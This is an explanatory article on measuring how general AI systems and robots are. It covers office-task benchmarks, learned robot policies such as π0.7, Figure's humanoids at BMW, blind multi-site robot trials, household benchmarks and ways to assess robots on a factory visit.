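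Because judges are free to choose the jobs, the test is hard to prepare for, but its results are also hard to compare, since one judge may set an easier job than another. Having skilled people do the same jobs gives a baseline for each. Several days of work with human callers and human test-takers would also cost far more than running a benchmark, so the test could serve as an occasional check on cheaper ones, but probably not as a way to track every new model.

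### Figures that bear on generality

Speed and cost are evidence only of productivity. Axios reported that models completed GDPval tasks about a hundred times faster than experts, but their speed, like a calculator's, doesn't show what else they can do. Even large time savings across a whole office can come from a few kinds of task.

Suppose a firm handles equal numbers of invoices and letters, and each takes an employee five hours. The firm runs every job through an AI system, and an employee spends an hour checking each result. Half the results are good enough to use, and the employee redoes the rest from scratch. The average employee time per job falls to 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 hours, a saving of 30%. The saving is the same whether the system does half of each kind of job or all of the invoices and none of the letters.

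Results for each occupation would distinguish these two cases, but they should count only work that the system completed without help. Epoch AI's average of 82% usefully indicates how much a model might help Epoch's staff, but it includes partial success on tasks that a person still has to finish. The Remote Labor Index's automation rate counts only finished jobs, so it is closer to what an observer needs, provided the results are broken down by type of work.

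A system's lowest category score is informative because a narrow system will usually score near zero in some category, however high its average is. But a small sample can produce a zero by chance. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of passing each task and is tested on five tasks in each of 44 occupations. It has a one in 32 chance of failing all five tasks in a given occupation, and about a 75% chance of doing so in at least one of the 44. With 30 tasks per occupation, the chance of at least one zero would be about one in 24 million. An examiner who finds a zero on five tasks should therefore set more tasks of that kind before concluding that the system can't do them.

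## Production robots and general-purpose robots

A robot that handles physical objects has to cope with parts that slip, tilt or arrive in the wrong place. It can be hard to see how well a robot does this on a production line, because engineers work hard to prevent these problems. A factory can make millions of parts with robots that would fail if one part lay a few centimetres to the left.

### How a conventional industrial robot works

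An engineer sets up a conventional industrial robot by guiding the arm to each point on its path, or by planning the path on a computer, and the controller stores the positions. When the robot runs, sensors measure the joint angles many times a second and the motors correct any deviation. The arm can repeat a movement to within a fraction of a millimetre all day. But in the simplest setups the controller has no information about where the part is, so the gripper goes to the stored point and closes even if nothing is there.

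The method works because fixtures, which are frames with clamps and locating pins, hold the parts in known positions. Fixtures have to be accurate because the effect of a small error in angle grows with distance. If a panel 800 mm long sits half a degree askew, its far end is 800 × sin 0.5° ≈ 7 mm out of place, which could put a weld in the wrong spot.

Most of the other sensors only detect problems. One checks that a part has arrived, another detects unexpected resistance, and a light curtain detects anyone stepping into the work area. When one detects a problem, the robot stops and waits for a person. Some robots also have a camera that measures how far a part is out of position, so the controller can shift the path by the same amount. This is enough for a part lying crooked on a conveyor, but for a part of a different shape, someone usually has to program a new path and may have to design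 a new gripper.

On the valve-body line, engineers have removed most of the variation before the arm moves. The foundry keeps the metal blanks to a set size, a feeder turns them the same way up, a fixture clamps them, and a camera picks out defective parts. Ten thousand perfect valve bodies are evidence that this engineering works. To find out how much variation the robot itself can handle, engineers would have to remove the fixture and tip the blanks into a bin.

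The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in operation worldwide. Factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than the year before. The average is now 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, and South Korea has 1,066. The federation uses an official definition of an industrial robot as a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". People do the reprogramming, so meeting this definition does not show general capability.

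FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, has one of the best-known unstaffed factories. The magazine Business 2.0 reported in 2003 that robots had been building other robots there since 2001, about 50 a day, and could run unsupervised for up to 30 days. The company turned off the heating and air conditioning as well as the lights. A line that runs for a month without supervision must be very reliable, and its engineers must have foreseen nearly everything that would happen on it.

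### Robots that learn their movements

A robot's *policy* is the program that turns its sensor readings into movements. Researchers can write the policy by hand or learn it by training a neural network on recordings of people operating robots. A *vision-language-action model* is a learned policy that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into motor commands.

One example is π0.7, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, described in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It receives the positions of the robot's joints and images from up to four cameras, including some from the previous few seconds. When the instruction is broad, such as "clean the kitchen", a second model supplies the next step, such as "open the fridge door". An image generator can also produce a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, for instance with the gripper on the fridge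 handle. The picture makes the instruction more precise by showing how to hold the handle, which the words don't specify.

The main model then produces the next 50 motor commands, which is one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 before switching to a newer set based on new images. If someone moves a cup, the next set of commands can account for its new position. The policy needs no stored path or fixture, although it may still fail if the new scene differs too much from its training data.

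### One task at high volume: Figure's robots at BMW

BMW Group tested a Figure 02, a humanoid robot made by the company Figure, in a trial lasting several weeks. The robot placed sheet-metal parts in fixtures. After the trial, Figure's robots worked on an active assembly line at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that two robots took part in the 11-month project.

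Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts. In each cycle, a robot took three metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a welding fixture, and conventional robots then did the welding. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is about 30,000 cycles, which matches the number of cars in the title. BMW Group says the plant has more than 2,000 robots in its body shop and builds more than 1,500 vehicles a day, so 30,000 cars is about 20 days of production.

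The robots averaged 72 parts an hour. The required cycle time of 84 seconds would allow nearly 129, but the robots may have spent some time waiting for the line.

Figure aimed for its robot to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift. A ten-hour shift at full speed has about 430 cycles, so the robot could get about four wrong and still meet the target. Figure also aimed for zero interventions per shift, meaning that no one would have to pause or reset the robot. It published these targets but not the actual number of interventions, so an outsider can't tell whether the robots worked almost alone or needed help every hour.

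The job required more than following a stored path. A robot had to pick up metal sheets and place them to within 5 mm in about two seconds, work that BMW's employees normally do. But it was only one task, and the fixture still held the parts for the welding robots.

The time it took to start the work is more informative about the range of tasks the robots can do. Figure delivered the robots within six months of first getting the model running, and full deployment began within ten. That suggests roughly four months of testing and preparation at the plant for one loading job, although first deployments are usually slow and the robot was new. BMW next plans to have the newer Figure 03 put parts in order for the assembly line, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*. The engineering hours needed for this second job would be better evidence of how general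 the robots are than another 90,000 metal parts loaded.

### Familiar chores in unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence tested an earlier model in three homes that were not in its training data. The robots had to do chores such as putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket (*π0.5*, 2025). Each score is an average over ten trials and roughly measures the share of steps completed, so a robot that moved half the dishes got about 50%. The robots succeeded consistently in all three homes.

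In a separate experiment in mock homes, the researchers varied the number of locations in part of the training data from 3 to 104. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes, which is good evidence that it had learned something about homes in general.

Still, the chores were similar to those in the training data, so the experiments tested new instances of familiar tasks. The later model, π0.7, also attempted new tasks. It could do some short ones immediately, such as wiping headphones or pressing the plunger of a French press. Longer tasks, such as cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, were too complex for a single instruction, so a person coached the robot with steps like "pick up the sweet potato". Ai and colleagues then used the coaching sessions to train a model to give the steps, and the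 robot did about as well with that model as with the coach. The coaching is outside help, but it is much less work than recording new movements or designing a fixture.

Two other experiments tested whether the robot was repeating familiar behaviour. In one, the researchers reversed a chore from the training data by asking the robot to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin. As with arithmetic in base 9, a system that falls back on habit will get this wrong. π0.7 did much better at this than the company's earlier models.

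In the other test, π0.7 had to fold shirts with a large two-armed robot for which the company had no laundry data. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time. The model often gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the bigger arms, whereas people operating the smaller robots in the training data had usually tilted the gripper.

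π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, and 60–80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues caution that with so much training data, it is hard to be sure what is truly unseen. For example, they had collected no robot recordings of the air fryer task, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in data from outside the company. An outside observer would do better to bring an unusual object or invent a chore than to trust a list of "unseen" tasks.

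### What an examiner can vary

Saying that a robot "works in new situations" can mean many things. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 kinds of change an examiner can make to a task, and groups them by whether they affect what the robot sees, the instruction it receives, the movements it has to make, or some combination. These are some of the changes for the task "put carrot on plate", with a few examples added.

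| What changes | Example | What the robot has to cope with |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | The sink is a different colour | A new image, but the same movements |
| Instruction | "Put the orange object on the plate" | New words, but the same movements |
| Position | The carrot lies somewhere else | A new image and new movements |
| Object | A zucchini replaces the carrot | A new image, new words and new movements |
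| Hidden property | The carrot is heavier than it looks | New movements, with no visible warning |
| Robot | The arm has a different gripper | A new image and new movements |

Changing one thing at a time shows what caused a failure. If the robot can put the carrot on the plate but fails when the examiner calls it "the orange object", the problem is the robot's understanding of language, not its grip.

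Gao and colleagues tested several openly available models on 55 variations of four simple tasks. The models did poorly with most kinds of change. They handled changes in appearance, other than a moved camera, better than changes that required different movements. They were also weak at understanding reworded or indirect instructions, even though each was built on a language model. Newer models do better, but the method still applies.

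How well a model performed under one group of changes was almost unrelated to how well it performed under another, with an average correlation of 0.02. This figure comes from only a few models, but it is a reason not to assume that a robot that can handle a new tablecloth can also handle a new object. Each model had only five attempts at each variation, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any one variation.

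### Blind trials in many places

Developers can prepare for a fixed list of variations. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities instead chose their own tasks and scenes. A central server assigned two policies without naming them, so the evaluator couldn't favour one. The evaluator ran one after the other with the objects in the same places, scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100 and recorded which was better.

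The standard way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ, and the chance that policy A beats policy B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

Two policies of equal ability each have a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger policy about a 73% chance. Atreya and colleagues used an extended version that accounts for task difficulty. To check their rankings, they also had all seven policies attempt every task, which took 4,284 runs. Rankings from the 612 blind comparisons matched these full results much better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did. This check somewhat favours the new method because the full results came from the same tasks and places as the blind comparisons.

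A ranking doesn't show whether even the best robot is any good. If two robots both fail to open a drawer, one can still win by getting closer. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger project, therefore also records whether each robot completed the task. It estimates the chance of success with the same formula, but replaces the second policy's ability with the task's difficulty, much as the Epoch Capabilities Index does with benchmarks. The estimated difficulty falls when both robots succeed and rises when both fail.

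Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, the project carried out 5,699 blind comparisons at 124 sites, including offices, libraries, homes, food courts and factories. The policies had no training on these tasks. Evaluators rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The robots completed 30.7% of tasks rated 1 to 4 and 0.4% of those rated 9 or 10. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of six categories, which included placing objects, opening and closing things, and handling cloth.

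Five of the eight systems were specialised robot models, known as vision-language-action models. The other three, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, were general-purpose AI models. In 901 head-to-head trials, the general-purpose models made more progress 394 times, the robot models 265 times, and the rest were ties. Astra and Opus 5.5 were ahead by 11 or 12 percentage points on average, while Grok was behind by 7.5. Astra and Opus 5.5 can also do office work, so controlling a robot arm about as well as the specialised models is further evidence of their breadth, even though both kinds of model usually failed.

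Nguyen and colleagues also tested the five robot models after preparing them for the tasks. For each of 20 tasks, people recorded 100 demonstrations at the test site, on the same robot used in the test. The researchers trained every model on these demonstrations and gave it 25 attempts. The table shows the average success rates for three of the models.

| Robot | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | G0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
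| SO-101, a low-cost arm | 77.6% | 82.4% | 40.0% |
| Franka, a research arm | 84.0% | 42.4% | 16.0% |
| YAM, a pair of arms | 93.6% | 20.0% | 75.2% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The tasks differed from those in the blind trials and from robot to robot, so the percentages can't be compared exactly. But an observer who saw only π0.5's 93.6% might greatly overestimate what it could do in an unfamiliar library. Preparation also changed how the models ranked. On the Franka arm, π0.5 came last of the five robot models in the blind trials but first after training on the demonstrations. Results with preparation are therefore more relevant to a buyer with one job to fill, while a forecaster interested in unprepared work should look at results without it.

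The last row shows that a robot's shape can be a poor guide to its capability. None of the five models completed any of the humanoid's tasks, which included hanging up keys and carrying a box.

The blind rankings were more reliable for the Franka and YAM robots than for the SO-101. Nguyen and colleagues split the sites into two random halves and ranked the systems separately in each. About 85% of pairs came out in the same order for the Franka and YAM, compared with 59% for the SO-101, which is not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

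### Household benchmarks and the coffee test

Long chores are much cheaper to test in simulation. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, simulated robots attempted 100 household tasks. The main score, Q, is the fraction of a task's goal conditions that the robot satisfies (*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, 2026). If the goal is to put four books in a box and the robot packs three, Q is 0.75, but the task doesn't count as a success.

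*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports some of the best results, from 1,000 attempts on the challenge's public test scenes.

| Version | Complete successes | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 27.2% | 70 of 100 |
| Several models | 40.6% | 80 of 100 |
| Complete system | 45.4% | 88 of 100 |

The last column measures breadth, but by a low standard. With ten attempts per task, a robot that succeeds only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8^10). The complete system's average Q was 0.64, so its failed attempts often made partial progress.

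Entrants can train on demonstrations of the challenge's tasks, so a high score mainly shows that a robot can handle new instances of chores it was trained on. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes the entry of the team that finished ninth. The team used a trained version of π0.5 for most tasks and GPT-6 Astra for 14 that were hard for π0.5. On those 14, Astra had a Q of 0.639 and π0.5 had 0.108. This is impressive for a general-purpose model, but the team chose in advance which tasks to give it, and someone would have to make that choice again for any new task.

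Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a simpler test, which almost anyone could run at home. A robot has to enter a house it has never seen and make a cup of coffee. It must find the coffee machine, coffee, water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. The mug is not held in a fixture, and no two kitchens are alike.

π0.7 can make espresso about as well as a model trained specially for it, but espresso making was in its training data. That is closer to the BMW job than to Wozniak's test. Its attempts to follow instructions in four unseen kitchens are more relevant, although those instructions broke each job into three to six steps.

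A specialist robot could also pass Wozniak's test, because the task is known in advance. A robot trained to make coffee in 10,000 kitchens might be unable to make toast. The homeowner could guard against this by choosing the chore after the robot arrives.

### Comparing robots by output and by changeover

Suppose a factory has a conventional robot with fixtures and a mobile robot with a learned policy. The figures below are invented, but 10 hours of human work is plausible for the mobile robot, since recording 100 two-minute demonstrations would take 3 hours and 20 minutes and leave the rest for setup and checking.

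| Measure | Conventional robot | Learned robot |
|---|---|---|
| Parts per hour | 600 | 60 |
| Time to start a new task | 240 hours | 8 hours |
| People's time to start a new task | 300 hours | 10 hours |
| People's time while running | Almost none | 6 minutes per hour |

The conventional robot is ten times as productive once it is running. But the learned robot can start a new task 30 times as fast, with one-thirtieth of the human effort. If a customer orders N parts of a new kind, the conventional robot finishes after 240 + N/600 hours and the learned one after 8 + N/60. For 1,000 parts, that is about 242 hours against 25. For 100,000 parts, it is about 407 hours against 1,675. The two take equally long when

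N = (240 − 8) / (1/60 − 1/600) ≈ 15,500 parts.

Measured by human labour, the learned robot keeps its advantage for larger orders. It needs 10 + N/600 hours of people's time for an order of N parts, including help while it runs. The conventional robot needs 300 hours, so the learned robot uses less labour for any order under 174,000 parts.

The size of the order determines which robot a factory should buy, but not which one is more general. As with the two office suppliers, judging generality means comparing the time and effort each robot needs to start tasks that have little in common.

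### What to record on a factory visit

A visitor can time a changeover from the last good part of the old kind to the first good part of the new kind. The record should include everyone who worked on the changeover, including engineers in another building and anyone who prepared tools the week before. Car factories have long been able to change the heavy dies in a metal press in under ten minutes by preparing the next die while the press is still running. This speed comes from excellent planning, and the press can still make only the shapes for which somebody has made a die. A visitor can learn more by asking for a job that isn't on the schedule than by timing a planned changeover.

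The visitor can also count the fixtures, guides and feeders around the robot and ask which it could do without. If the success rate holds after staff remove a fixture, the robot is handling variation that the fixture used to prevent. Some fixtures have to stay for other reasons. At BMW, the parts had to be clamped for the welding robots, whether or not Figure's robots could have managed without the clamps.

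Interventions per hour are easy to count, but the count should include help from remote operators. One laundry-folding company that works with Physical Intelligence tracks how often its remote specialists step in, along with folding quality and the time per garment. A short visit can't establish that interventions are rare. By the rule of three, a visitor who sees no interventions in a ten-hour shift can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 0.3 an hour, or three per shift. The visitor would have to see three such shifts in a row to be equally confident that the average is below one per shift.

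Finally, the visitor can ask an operator to move a part while the robot is working, if it is safe. A robot following a stored path will close its gripper on nothing and probably stop. One with a camera may find the part if it is still in view and the right way up. A robot with a good learned policy may also pick up a part that has tipped over or slid behind something else. Even then, this only shows that the robot can recover during its usual task. The visitor should next hand it an object it has never handled and ask it to do something useful with it.
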